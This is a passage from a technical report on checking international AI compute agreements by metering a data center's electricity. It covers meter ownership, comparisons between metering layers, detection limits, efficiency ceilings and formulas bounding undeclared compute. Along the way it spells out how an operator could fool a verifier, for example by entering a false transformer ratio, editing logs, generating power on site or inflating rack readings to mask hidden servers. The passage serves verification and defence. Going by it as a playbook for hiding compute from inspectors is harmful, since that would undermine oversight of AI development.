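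Operators also usually own the rack PDUs, UPSs and switchgear meters, hire the contractors who test them, and run the software that collects the data. An operator could deliberately enter a wrong transformer ratio, and it would look like an installer's mistake. In a shared building, a landlord who runs these meters and charges tenants by the kilowatt-hour loses money when one reads low. A tenant's submeter can therefore be nearly as good evidence about that tenant as a utility's meter.

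Unlike the other meters, the revenue meter is controlled by the utility. Under a New York rule reproduced by the legal publisher Justia, only representatives of the state's power authority or the local utility may break a meter's seals. Utilities also protect the wiring. In Washington State, Snohomish PUD's *Section 5 Meters and Service Entrance Equipment* requires seals on enclosures that contain unmetered conductors, and the utility treats unauthorized breaking of a seal as evidence of fraud. Jackson Energy Authority's *Meter Obstructions & Tampering* prohibits any wiring that carries power around the meter.

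The data center operator does not control every copy of the utility's data. According to Justia's *Texas Administrative Code*, customers in Texas automatically consent to their meter data going to the utility, the electricity retailer and the grid operator. To falsify the history, a data center operator would have to change all three sets of records. The data can still change legitimately, because rule text from ERCOT (2010) requires corrected data and adjusted bills when a meter proves inaccurate. A verifier should therefore ask for the latest version of each month's figures.

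| Meter | Usual owner | Where readings go first | A simple way for the operator to mislead a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU sensor | operator | driver on the operator's server | forge or replay the values |
| Server sensors | operator | server's management controller | edit the collected log |
| Rack PDU | operator or landlord | monitoring software | edit the log, or plug a server in elsewhere |
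| UPS and switchgear meters | operator or landlord | building software | enter a wrong transformer ratio |
| Revenue meter | utility | utility's billing system | generate power on site |

The readings that need the smallest correction for cooling and losses are therefore the ones that depend most on the operator's honesty.

### Meters that the verifier installs

A verifier could get around this problem by installing its own meters. Kimpson and colleagues favor meters that technicians can add to existing data centers, for example by clamping them to an input cable, and then secure against tampering. They expect the meters to be at the input of a rack or a whole facility, because few agreements would give a verifier access to the wiring of individual GPUs.

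Computing centers have used similar equipment for research. For *Catch Me If You Can* (2020), researchers placed a sensor in line with the PDU of a 36-server rack at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and recorded 120 values a second. Grid operators use this type of instrument on transmission lines, and the researchers used a version made for local distribution networks. *First Experiences With Validating and Using the Cray Power Management Database Tool* (2014) checked the built-in power data of the Swiss supercomputer Piz Daint against the building's meters. The PDUs that fed the fan cabinets couldn't report energy continuously, so the researchers attached meters that took a reading every second. In both cases the owner of the machines wanted the measurement to succeed, so neither study tested whether the meters could be defeated.

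Cost depends on how many meters the verifier needs. The example site would have 250 racks, each with five servers and two power feeds. At the Better Buildings guide's $3,000 to $10,000 per permanent meter, metering every rack would cost $1.5 million to $5 million. That is about 0.5–1.7% of the cost of the site's GPUs, which would be $300 million at the price of $30,000 per H100 used in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. A dozen meters at the UPS outputs would cost at most $120,000 but couldn't show which racks used the electricity.

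Access is a harder problem. Gargiulo and Kulp expect a verifier's probe to need physical access and probably continuous monitoring on site. The operator may also suspect that the device contains hidden equipment for spying or sabotage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that both sides agree on one simple, open-source design. The operator could then scan the devices and take a random sample apart, and the verifier could regularly check the seals on another sample. Inspectors could read the logs on site with the operator's staff watching, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities, so the meters would need no internet connection.

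Even a slow meter records information that a company would want to keep from competitors, such as when a training run started, how long it lasted and how busy the servers were afterwards. The verifier could agree to take away only monthly totals and leave the detailed record in a sealed device. It could then study the detail later only if the agreement let inspectors examine the record after an unexplained result.

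Installing meters can also interrupt computing. Electricians can clip current transformers around a live cable, but a meter also needs a connection to measure voltage, and a sensor wired in line requires switching the circuit off. If each of the 250 racks lost power for an hour, the site would lose 0.14% of a month's rack-hours. The loss could be larger because a large training run can stop when one rack loses power. Installing the meters between runs, or switching off one of the two power feeds at a time, would avoid most of that.

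A verifier that installs its own sensor still relies on the operator for some inputs. In the experiment for *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, the verifier owned the current probe on an H200 and compared its readings with earlier recordings of permitted work. When those recordings contained only permitted work, the method flagged at least 99.9% of five-second stretches of prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. But the recordings came from the operator's chips. When 18 of the 340 stretches used to set the alarm threshold were training (90 seconds in total), the method completely missed a run that trained alongside permitted work. It also raised no false alarms, which might have alerted the verifier to the problem.

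### The case for secured reporting from the chip

Another approach is to make the chip's own reports trustworthy. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor. The second processor would have access to everything that goes in and out of the chip and sign statements about it with a secret key. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase the key. Processors on many chips could combine their records into one claim, such as that training a model took less than a set number of FLOP, without revealing the exact number or how the company trained the model.

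A power meter can't match that, because its readings can only set an upper limit on the compute used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that on-chip mechanisms will leave the smallest margin of error, because every other method has to infer from outside what the chip did. On-chip mechanisms could also protect trade secrets better than a meter whose detailed records an inspector might read.

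They are hard to build. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge several unsolved technical problems and expect that early versions may have to compromise on security. When the same chip does the AI work and checks it, the pressure to sell faster chips competes with the need for secure ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that replacing 4 million H100s because of a security flaw would cost $120 billion. NVIDIA already offers a mode, Confidential Computing, that protects data while the GPU processes it. According to Monfared and colleagues, researchers have broken it at low cost, and NVIDIA says the mode does not cover advanced physical attacks.

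Progress has also been slow. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart wrote in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that developers could probably design and test one version of Petrie and colleagues' approach in under two years and add it to existing chips. In November 2026, Kimpson and colleagues wrote in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the tamper-resistant reporting paths and verifiable monitoring firmware this would need still didn't exist. Scher and Thiergart also argue that physical inspections can often stand in for technology that isn't ready, which is a good reason to begin with meters and inspectors while work on secure chips continues.

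Checks built into chips can be used together with checks by separate devices. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four included checks built into chips, and the same four included checks by separate devices. If chips signed their own energy totals, an operator couldn't edit the logs unnoticed. Comparing those totals with the reading from a sealed meter on the rack could then reveal a chip whose signed total was false.

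### How to reconcile two layers

Until chips can do that, a verifier can look for false or missing readings by comparing meters at two points on the power path. This works because nearly all the energy that passes an upper meter must reach the equipment below it or turn into heat on the way. The comparison takes five steps:

1. Choose a period that both sets of meters cover, and read all of them at its start and end.
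2. Add up the lower meters' readings to get L.
3. Estimate M, the energy lost in wiring and conversion between the two layers plus the energy used by equipment that no lower meter covers.
4. Subtract both from the upper reading U.
5. Compare the result with the error that the meters and the estimate could produce together.

remainder = U − (L + M)

Comparing two layers over too short a period magnifies the effect of any difference between their clocks. If the clocks differ by 10 seconds when a pause in training cuts the example site's load by about 7 MW, the layers' average power will appear to differ by about 80 kW over 15 minutes, but by less than 1 kW over a day.

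Comparing meters over too long a period can hide a short burst of activity. An average discrepancy of 95 kW over 30 days comes to 68 MWh, which 375 undeclared servers would use in one day. A daily comparison would show a discrepancy of 2.85 MW that day, so a verifier should compare both daily and monthly totals.

The combined error depends on whether the lower meters err independently. For N lower meters with similar loads, each accurate to a fraction e, the error in their total is:

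- independent errors: u(L) = e × L / √N
- a shared error: u(L) = e × L

Like the errors of a revenue meter and its transformers, those in U, L and M normally combine as the square root of the sum of squares:

detection limit = √(u(U)² + u(L)² + u(M)²)

For a worst-case limit, the verifier adds the three instead.

M is the hardest term to establish. On the Sierra supercomputer in the United States, each wall-mounted meter covered 360 servers, and a database recorded the energy that servers used for each job. *Understanding Power and Energy Utilization in Large Scale Production Physics Simulation Codes* (2022) describes how researchers related the two. They put an extra meter on one rack's network switches, found that the switches typically drew 15 W per server, and concluded that power supplies and other losses added 15%.

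This was reasonable in a laboratory studying its own machine. But if a verifier set the loss figure by comparing the meters in this way, the power drawn by any hidden equipment already running behind the upper meter would be counted as loss. At the example site, a loss figure 5 percentage points too high could hide about 60 undeclared servers. The figure should instead come from manufacturers' efficiency data or from a test with known loads.

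The two layers also need separate sensors. On IBM's POWER9 servers, the management controller and a controller on the processor report the same total power. *Evaluating the Energy Measurements of the IBM POWER9 On-Chip Controller* (2023) notes that both values may come from the same sensors, so their agreement is not evidence that either is accurate. Similarly, under Indian metering regulations that CBIP publishes, a "check meter" uses the same current and voltage transformers as the main meter. Comparing the two meters would reveal a fault in the main meter, but not a transformer that read 0.3% low, because that error would affect both equally.

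### The detection limit at the example site

If all the rack meters shared a 1% error, their total for the servers' 9.5 MW would be off by 95 kW, the power drawn by 12.5 servers or 100 GPUs. A comparison using these meters couldn't reliably detect a hidden load smaller than that, even if it had no other errors.

Suppose the verifier has installed class 0.2 meters with ordinary 0.3% transformers at the UPS outputs, which deliver 10.2 MW. The network and storage equipment has no meters, so the verifier estimates its 0.5 MW load to within 10%. The verifier also estimates the 0.2 MW of losses after the UPSs to within 25%.

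| Source of error | Independent errors | Shared error in rack meters | All at their limits in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPS output meters | 48 kW | 48 kW | 82 kW |
| 250 rack meters | 6 kW | 95 kW | 95 kW |
| Network and storage estimate | 50 kW | 50 kW | 50 kW |
| Loss estimate | 50 kW | 50 kW | 50 kW |
| Detection limit | 86 kW | 128 kW | 277 kW |
| Equivalent number of servers | 11 | 17 | 36 |

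If someone connected 50 undeclared servers between the UPSs and the rack meters, the remainder would be about 380 kW, above even the most cautious limit. Ten servers would add 76 kW and would probably go unnoticed. A remainder of 200 kW would justify recalibrating the meters before accusing anyone. If the verifier had to rely on the UPSs' own displays, even the 50 servers could go unnoticed.

Comparing GPU readings with server meters gives a much weaker check. Each server at the site uses 2.8 kW for things other than GPUs, and that amount changes with the workload. If the verifier could predict it to within 10%, and the predictions were off in the same direction on every server, the uncertainty would be 350 kW across the site. An operator could then understate GPU power by nearly 6% without the comparison showing it.

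Repeating the comparison at different loads can distinguish a calibration error from a hidden load. If the rack meters all read 1% low, the remainder is 95 kW when the servers are busy but about 23 kW when they are idle. Twelve hidden servers running steadily would make the remainder about 91 kW in both cases. An operator could defeat this test by running the hidden servers only when the declared ones were busy, so the verifier would still need to check some rack meters with a portable instrument.

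### What an unexplained remainder means

When the remainder is larger than the combined error, the upper meter recorded energy that the lower readings and the estimate don't account for. The cause could be undeclared computing, an air handler on a UPS circuit, a wrong transformer ratio or a rack left off the list. The size and timing of the remainder can narrow the search, but someone has to trace the cables to find the cause.

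A negative remainder means that the lower meters recorded more energy than the upper one did. The usual causes are double counting and calibration errors, but batteries discharging or an undeclared generator connected between the two layers would have the same effect.

A remainder near zero is weaker evidence if the operator controls the lower readings. Suppose the operator with 50 undeclared servers raised all the rack readings in the log by 4%. The remainder would disappear, and each declared server would appear to draw 7.9 kW instead of 7.6 kW. A draw of 7.9 kW is normal for an H100 server training a language model. The verifier's upper meter would still have recorded the undeclared servers' energy, so a limit calculated from the site total would still hold, but the verifier would attribute that energy to the declared servers. For the same reason, a verifier shouldn't subtract energy from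 the total as cooling, storage or other overhead based on a meter that the operator can alter.

Comparing meters also cannot reveal undeclared work on declared servers, because every meter counts the electricity that work uses. Kimpson and colleagues found that even a trusted power total only weakly limits how much of this work can be hidden, and that the limit is tighter if the verifier can re-run the declared work.

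## The compute bound each layer supports

Multiplying the energy metered at each layer by the efficiency ceiling gives an upper limit on the example site's compute for the month. The obvious ceiling for an H100 is its peak speed divided by its power limit.

*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* derives the peak speed from the chip's design. An H100 has 132 processing blocks. In the 16-bit number formats common in AI training, each block can do 4,096 operations per clock cycle, and the clock runs at up to 1,830 megahertz (MHz) for this kind of arithmetic:

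132 × 4,096 × 1.83 × 10⁹ ≈ 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

That is 989 TFLOP/s, where one TFLOP is a trillion operations. NVIDIA's datasheet gives 1,979 TFLOP/s for the same formats, but that figure assumes the chip can skip half of the operations because they involve zeros. At the chip's 700 W limit, the ceiling is:

989 × 10¹² / 700 ≈ 1.41 × 10¹² FLOP per joule

The site's GPUs used 4,320 MWh, or about 1.56 × 10¹³ joules, enough for at most 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table gives the same calculation for the other layers.

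| Basis | FLOP in the month | Likely error | Coverage | Time resolution | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU sensors, 4,320 MWh | at most 2.2 × 10²⁵ | about 5%, perhaps shared by all GPUs | GPUs and their memory | new value every 0.1 s, often logged every 30 s | operator |
| Rack PDUs, 6,840 MWh | at most 3.5 × 10²⁵ | about 1% | whole servers | seconds | operator or landlord |
| Meters on all IT equipment, 7,200 MWh | at most 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 5% for UPS displays, 0.8% for good added meters | servers, network, storage | from seconds to a month | operator or landlord |
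| Revenue meter, 8,640 MWh | at most 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 0.8% in the worst case | everything the grid supplies | 15 minutes | utility |
| Chip count × peak speed | at most 2.6 × 10²⁵ | none if the count is right | the GPUs that an inspector counted | none | verifier, after an inspection |
| Chip count × 40% of peak speed | about 1.0 × 10²⁵ (an estimate) | depends on the 40% | the same GPUs | none | operator, who declares the percentage |

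The last row estimates the compute the site actually used. The 40% in that row is the model FLOP utilization (MFU), the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, training commonly reaches about 50%, so 40% is an ordinary figure. The estimate is less than half the tightest limit in the table and less than a quarter of the revenue meter's limit.

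At the example site, only the GPU sensors give a tighter limit on compute than counting the chips. The limit converts energy to compute using a GPU's speed at 700 W, so multiplying the chip count by peak speed is the same as assuming that every GPU drew 700 W all month. A meter can therefore improve on the count only if it reads less than 700 W per GPU. The site's GPUs average 600 W, but its server meters read 950 W per GPU, its IT meters 1,000 W and its revenue meter 1,200 W.

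Measurement error has little effect on this comparison. The revenue meter's worst-case error raises its limit from 4.40 × 10²⁵ to 4.43 × 10²⁵. Even if every GPU sensor read 5% low, the corrected limit would be 2.3 × 10²⁵, still below the limit from the chip count.

The upper meters give a tighter bound when a site is idle for most of the month. The example site would draw about 3.6 MW with its servers idle. If it trained for 10 days and idled for 20, it would average 6.4 MW, and the bound from the revenue meter would be 2.3 × 10²⁵. The bound from the chip count alone would still be 2.6 × 10²⁵.

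Combining the chip count with the server meters would work much better. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using meters on the PDUs to count chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they were active. An idle H100 server draws about a quarter of the power it uses in training, so busy days are easy to tell from idle ones in the readings. Ten days at peak speed on 10,000 GPUs come to 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the upper bound for the whole month.

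Upper meters also measure the electricity used by chips that nobody counted. The revenue meter's limit of 4.4 × 10²⁵ applies no matter how many H100s are on the site, as long as the grid supplies all of their electricity. The limit based on the chip count depends on the inspection having found every chip.

### Subtracting cooling and non-GPU equipment

A verifier can tighten the upper layers' limits by subtracting the least electricity that the other equipment could have used. At the server layer, subtracting the 1.28 kW that the non-GPU parts use at idle leaves 790 W per GPU.

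At the IT layer, the verifier also has to subtract the power drawn by network and storage equipment. If it can estimate that 0.5 MW to within 10%, it can safely subtract 0.45 MW.

For the whole site, if trusted submeters cover cooling and lighting, at most 10.27 MW reaches the UPS output, assuming the smallest plausible losses. Without those submeters, the verifier has to assume the lowest believable PUE (1.05 in the table).

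| Reading | Watts per GPU before | Limit before | Watts per GPU after | Limit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 950 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 790 | 2.9 × 10²⁵ |
| All IT equipment | 1,000 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 795 | 2.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Whole site, cooling metered | 1,200 | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 822 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Whole site, PUE of 1.05 assumed | 1,200 | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 938 | 3.4 × 10²⁵ |

With cooling metered, the revenue meter gives a limit only 4% higher than the server meters do. The remaining excess is mostly electricity that fans, processors and power supplies use beyond their idle use when the servers are busy. The corrected readings are all at least 700 W per GPU, so the chip count still gives a tighter limit for a busy month.

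To subtract more, the verifier would need measurements of the same kind of server under load. *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs* (Afzal, Li and Panzlaff, 2026) reports that on a cluster of older A40 and A100 servers running a mix of jobs, about 27% of each server's power went to fans, memory, storage, networking and similar parts. Taking 27% off the example site's server readings would leave 6.9 MW and give a limit of 2.5 × 10²⁵, slightly below the limit from the chip count. But the verifier couldn't defend that percentage for H100 servers without repeating the measurement on them.

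### Testing the efficiency ceiling

The energy limits so far use a ceiling of 1.41 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, calculated by dividing one datasheet number by another. An H100 might exceed that ceiling in some conditions, so a limit calculated from its energy could be too low.

One such condition is a slower clock. The energy a circuit needs for each operation rises with the square of its voltage, and a slower clock lets the chip run at a lower voltage. Lowering the voltage by 10% cuts that energy by 19%. But the chip also draws some power whether or not it is computing, and it draws that power for longer when the same work takes more time. Efficiency therefore peaks at a clock speed below the maximum.

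Afzal and colleagues measured this on four NVIDIA GPU models by changing the clock speed and the power limit separately. Power rose in proportion to the clock up to a transition speed fₜ, and faster than that beyond it:

power = W₀ + a₁f + a₂(f − fₜ)²  (for clock speeds f above fₜ)

W₀ is the power the chip draws regardless of clock speed, and a₁ and a₂ are constants fitted for each GPU and program. The fitted curves were typically within 1% of the measurements. In a stress test, an H200 reached 100 billion FLOP per joule with a slower clock, but only 80 billion with a lower power limit. The stress test uses a different kind of arithmetic from AI training, so the absolute figures don't apply to the H100 ceiling.

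Slower clocks also save energy in real training. In *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning*, Braga, Kemme and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on four A100s. At 1,170 MHz instead of the maximum 1,410, the run took 18% longer but used 22% less energy, which means 28% more FLOP per joule. At 1,290 MHz, it took 5% longer and used 9% less energy.

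Some energy savings come from waiting time and don't affect the ceiling on compute. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, NVIDIA, 2026) studies reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model writes answers and learns from their scores. It reports that lowering the GPUs' clock speeds cut their energy use by up to 28%, with a loss of speed under 1%. The largest savings came when some GPUs wrote the answers and others did the training, so that each group spent time waiting for the other. When the same GPUs did both jobs, the savings were 5–12%. Slowing a waiting GPU reduces waste, but it may not make the arithmetic itself more efficient.

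Ordinary training runs well below a chip's rated efficiency, so none of these training results shows a chip exceeding it. Kimpson and colleagues did measure an A100 exceeding it, in tests of 16-bit matrix multiplication. The A100's peak of 312 TFLOP/s at 400 W works out to 1.28 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. In the tests, the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on the numbers the chip multiplied. The lowest value corresponds to 17% more FLOP per joule than the rated figure, without a deliberately slower clock. The chip may need unusually simple numbers to reach that efficiency, so it probably wouldn't reach it in useful work.

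Number formats make a larger difference than clock speeds. An H100 can do 1,978 TFLOP/s in 8-bit formats, which doubles the ceiling. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) measured 7,700 TFLOP/s in a 4-bit format on the newer Blackwell chip, which is 96% of that chip's theoretical peak and almost eight times the H100's 16-bit speed. Even at 1,200 W, the most a GPU in a GB200 rack draws, that speed would give 6.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. A verifier who isn't sure which chips a site has would need a ceiling more than four times as high as the one used here.

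Whether low-precision operations should count depends partly on the rule. The former US reporting requirement counted both integer and floating-point operations, so a verifier couldn't have ignored 8-bit work. Kimpson and colleagues think anyone training a frontier model would very likely use 16-bit formats for most of the work.

Better software can raise efficiency too. When a chip runs at its power limit, a program that finishes sooner also uses less energy. *Joule is FLOP* (2026) presents matrix-multiplication code that ran on average 5% faster on a B200 and 7% faster on one version of the H100 than the best option in NVIDIA's library. A ceiling that a verifier measures with today's software therefore needs some margin.

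The table applies these possibilities to the example site, using the cautious guess that the 28% gain from Braga and colleagues' A100s would also apply to an H100 doing arithmetic at full speed.

| Assumption | FLOP per joule | Limit from GPU energy | Limit from chip count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, rated figures | 1.4 × 10¹² | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 16-bit, 28% more efficient | 1.8 × 10¹² | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
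| 8-bit, rated figures | 2.8 × 10¹² | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 5.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 8-bit, 28% more efficient | 3.6 × 10¹² | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 5.1 × 10²⁵ |

A slower clock can't raise the limit from the chip count, because it reduces the operations each chip can do per second. With the 28% margin, a GPU energy reading gives a lower limit than the chip count only if the GPUs average less than about 547 W. At the example site's 600 W, even readings from the sensors on the chips wouldn't lower the limit from an accurate count. At an average of 300 W, they would cut the 16-bit limit from 2.6 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁵.

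The choice of ceiling could also decide whether a reading rules out a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the former US threshold. With the rated 16-bit ceiling, the revenue meter's uncorrected reading for this month allows at most 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below the threshold. With the highest ceiling in the table, the same reading allows up to 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so it no longer rules out the run. The chip count gives a limit of 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which still does.

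For ordinary work, the upper bound is usually far above the compute actually used. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) reports that an H100 multiplying small matrices in an 8-bit format did 218 TFLOP/s at 350 W. That is about 0.6 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, less than a quarter of the rated 8-bit efficiency. The bound has to assume the best-case efficiency, so a verifier who wants to estimate how much compute the site probably used needs a different method.

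### Estimating utilization from power

One method is to infer MFU from the GPUs' power draw. Enskat and Wiesner tested how closely the two are related, although they wanted to predict power from MFU so that simulations of training could include energy use. They calculated MFU as:

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) / peak FLOP per second

A token is a word or part of a word. Training on one token takes roughly six FLOP per model parameter, plus an amount that grows with the length of the text the model processes at once. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that is at least 4.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so the 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the example is enough to train it on at most 24 trillion tokens.

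Enskat and Wiesner trained language models on each GPU in up to 126 combinations of model, number format, text length and batch size (the number of text samples processed together). They fitted a straight line relating MFU to power for each GPU, and the average error in predicted power ranged from 3.5% to 13.7%. When they fitted a separate line for each combination of GPU, number format and batch size, the error fell to about 1%, not far above the variation between repeats of the same test.

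A verifier would have to use the line in reverse, to estimate MFU from power. On the A100, power rose by about 4.5 W for each percentage point of MFU. At 300 W, the 11% average error of the A100's single line is 33 W, or about 7 points of MFU, which is a wide margin when the A100's MFU averaged only 28% at the largest batch size. An error of 1% is 3 W, or less than one point if the slope is similar. Power therefore gives a good estimate of MFU only if the verifier also knows the number format and batch size, which it would normally learn from the operator.

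The relationship broke down when the batch held a single sample. The A100 then averaged 0.4% MFU but still drew 189 W, compared with 307 W at 28% MFU. Its arithmetic units were mostly waiting for data from memory, and the memory traffic used power too. Enskat and Wiesner expect the same problem when a model generates text one token at a time, so they don't recommend the method for inference. They also tested only one GPU at a time, so the runs didn't include the communication between GPUs that large training runs need.

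### How much undeclared compute a power reading leaves possible

A verifier usually has a declaration to check and wants to know how much undeclared work could also have run. Kimpson and colleagues derive a formula for this in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* They assume the verifier has a perfect, tamper-proof meter and that some other check has already confirmed that the declared work ran.

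The total energy has three parts:

E = r_d × C_d + r_u × C_u + E₀

C_d and C_u are the numbers of declared and undeclared operations, r_d and r_u are their average energies per operation, and E₀ is the overhead. The verifier knows E and C_d but has only bounds from laboratory measurements for the rest. r_d lies between r_lo and r_hi, r_u is at least r_min, and E₀ lies in a range of width ΔE₀.

An energy reading is suspicious only if it is too high for the declared work to explain. The verifier has to accept any total up to r_hi × C_d plus the highest plausible overhead. Combining that condition with the equation gives the most undeclared work that could go unnoticed:

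C_u ≤ [(r_hi − r_lo) × C_d + ΔE₀] / r_min

The limit grows with the amount of declared work, because the uncertainty about r_d applies to every declared operation. But the chips also need time for any extra work. If the declared work takes up a share h of the chips' peak capacity C_max, the undeclared work has to fit in the rest:

C_u ≤ (1 − h) × γ × C_max

Here γ is the peak speed of the undeclared work's number format divided by that of the declared work's. The smaller of the two limits applies. Kimpson and colleagues divide it by C_max and call the result β. A β of 1 means the verifier can't exclude as many undeclared operations as the chips could have done in the whole period in the declared format. Since one limit rises with h and the other falls, β is largest where they meet:

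largest β = γ × (s + b) / (s + γ)

In this formula, s = (r_hi − r_lo) / r_min and b = ΔE₀ / (r_min × C_max).

To get values for the formula, the researchers measured the energy of matrix multiplications on an A100. Across the formats and data they tried, the energy per operation varied 25-fold, from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules. The number format accounted for a factor of 13.5 and the values in the matrices for a factor of 1.9. Whether the data came from nearby or more distant memory changed the energy by only 4%. Checking the declared format therefore removes most of the uncertainty. For 16-bit numbers, the remaining range is 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

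The lowest energy use for undeclared work was 0.51 picojoules, in an 8-bit format. That format's peak speed is twice that of 16-bit, so γ is 2. The overhead range was 41 W wide. These values give s ≈ 2.14 and b ≈ 0.26. β is largest, at 1.16, when the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity. If the undeclared work also had to be in a 16-bit format, β would be 0.66.

The formula sets every unknown to its worst value at once, and one GPU may not be able to reach all of them together. Experiments on a second A100 confirmed that at least 0.41 is possible, so the true worst case for this chip is between 0.41 and 1.16.

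More information lowers β considerably:

| What the verifier knows, cumulatively | Largest β |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared format | 1.16 |
| Its energy per operation, from running it again on the verifier's own hardware | 0.34 |
| Any undeclared work would cost at least as much per operation as real language-model layers in the researchers' tests | 0.071 |
| The GPUs kept a program and its data loaded throughout | 0.059 |

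Rerunning the declared work helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed the operator used. Otherwise the energy per operation could differ between the two runs by a factor of about 1.5, and β would stay near 1. Kimpson and colleagues write that no method for establishing the clock speed is ready to use. They suggest that an antenna near the rack might detect it, because circuits emit radio waves at their switching frequency.

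The third row is based on measurements of two versions of a single layer from a language model, with its numbers converted to 8 bits. Each operation used at least 2.5 picojoules, five times the minimum in the first row. The researchers present this as a case study and don't claim that all useful computing takes that much energy.

If the example site's H100s behaved like these A100s, a β of 1.16 would correspond to 3.0 × 10²⁵ operations in the month, and a β of 0.059 to 1.5 × 10²⁴. These estimates are rough because the study covers one GPU model, relies on the chip's own energy counter, and does not establish how to extend the formula to many GPUs that share power supplies and cooling. With a meter outside the server, the overhead range would also include conversion losses and cooling, which would increase β.

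The formula also shows that busier sites are easier to check. The example site's declared work uses 40% of its capacity, almost exactly the level at which β is largest. If declared work used 80%, only a fifth of the chips' time would be left, and β could be at most 0.4 whatever the energy readings were.

### Three ways to account for a site's compute

The gap between the declared work and the limit is a problem for honest operators too. The example site's GPUs used enough energy to perform 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the operator can show only 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes three ways to do compute accounting, in which the verifier checks whether declared work accounts for nearly all of a site's compute.

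Part of the gap comes from the difference between model FLOP and hardware FLOP. During training, a chip runs the data through the model, then works backward through it to calculate how the model should change. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again. Model FLOP count each operation once, while hardware FLOP include the repeats. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run that a developer declares as 10²⁵ FLOP although the chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵. Both numbers are correct, but the electricity used reflects the larger one.

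**Option A** compares chip-hours. The verifier counts the hours that the chips were active and then calculates how many hours the declared work would have needed if it had run efficiently:

chip-hours accounted for = declared model FLOP / (peak FLOP per hour × MFU)

The verifier assumes a high MFU so that an operator can't gain spare compute by running more efficiently than expected. The example site's 10,000 GPUs were active for 7.2 million chip-hours in the month. If the verifier assumes an MFU of 50% and the operator achieved 40%, the declared work accounts for 80% of those chip-hours. The other 1.44 million, equivalent to 2,000 GPUs running all month, are unexplained even though the operator has hidden nothing.

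To avoid such false alarms, the verifier could use an MFU that similar sites have achieved, or help the operator reach the higher MFU. Even a good estimate of the achievable MFU would have a substantial margin of error.

**Option B** compares the declared and estimated compute in hardware FLOP. The verifier estimates the total from power readings and the chips' energy efficiency, then converts the declared model FLOP by multiplying it by an allowed ratio of hardware to model FLOP. At the example site, the estimate is 2.2 × 10²⁵ hardware FLOP if the verifier uses the rated ceiling. With an allowed ratio of 1.5, the declared 1.0 × 10²⁵ model FLOP accounts for 1.5 × 10²⁵ of that, or about 70%. With a ratio of 1, the strictest choice, it accounts for less than half.

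A realistic efficiency figure would close more of the gap, but it is hard to establish from outside the chip. According to the report, a verifier might be able to infer only a set of possible FLOP totals from the measurements, such as one for training and another for inference. The operator would then have to show results that match one of those totals. The operator would also have to stay within the allowed ratio, and a ratio of 1 would make training less efficient because it rules out recalculating results to save memory.

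In **Option C**, the verifier predicts the declared work's power draw over time, by running the work on similar hardware or modeling it, and counts the chip-hours whose recorded power pattern matches. This doesn't require an efficiency ceiling, but it does require finer readings than a monthly total. Researchers still need to establish whether a matching pattern reliably indicates how many chip-hours the work needed.

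Options A and B make conflicting assumptions about training. Option A assumes the operator ran the work as efficiently as possible, which often means recalculating some results, while the strictest version of Option B assumes the operator recalculated nothing. Inference has no backward pass, so hardware FLOP and model FLOP are normally equal and Option B is easier to apply.

Option C can be combined with either of the others, and it helps with a weakness in Option A. If an operator finds a way to exceed the MFU the verifier assumed, the method may also change the GPUs' power pattern, which would prompt the verifier to revise its estimate.
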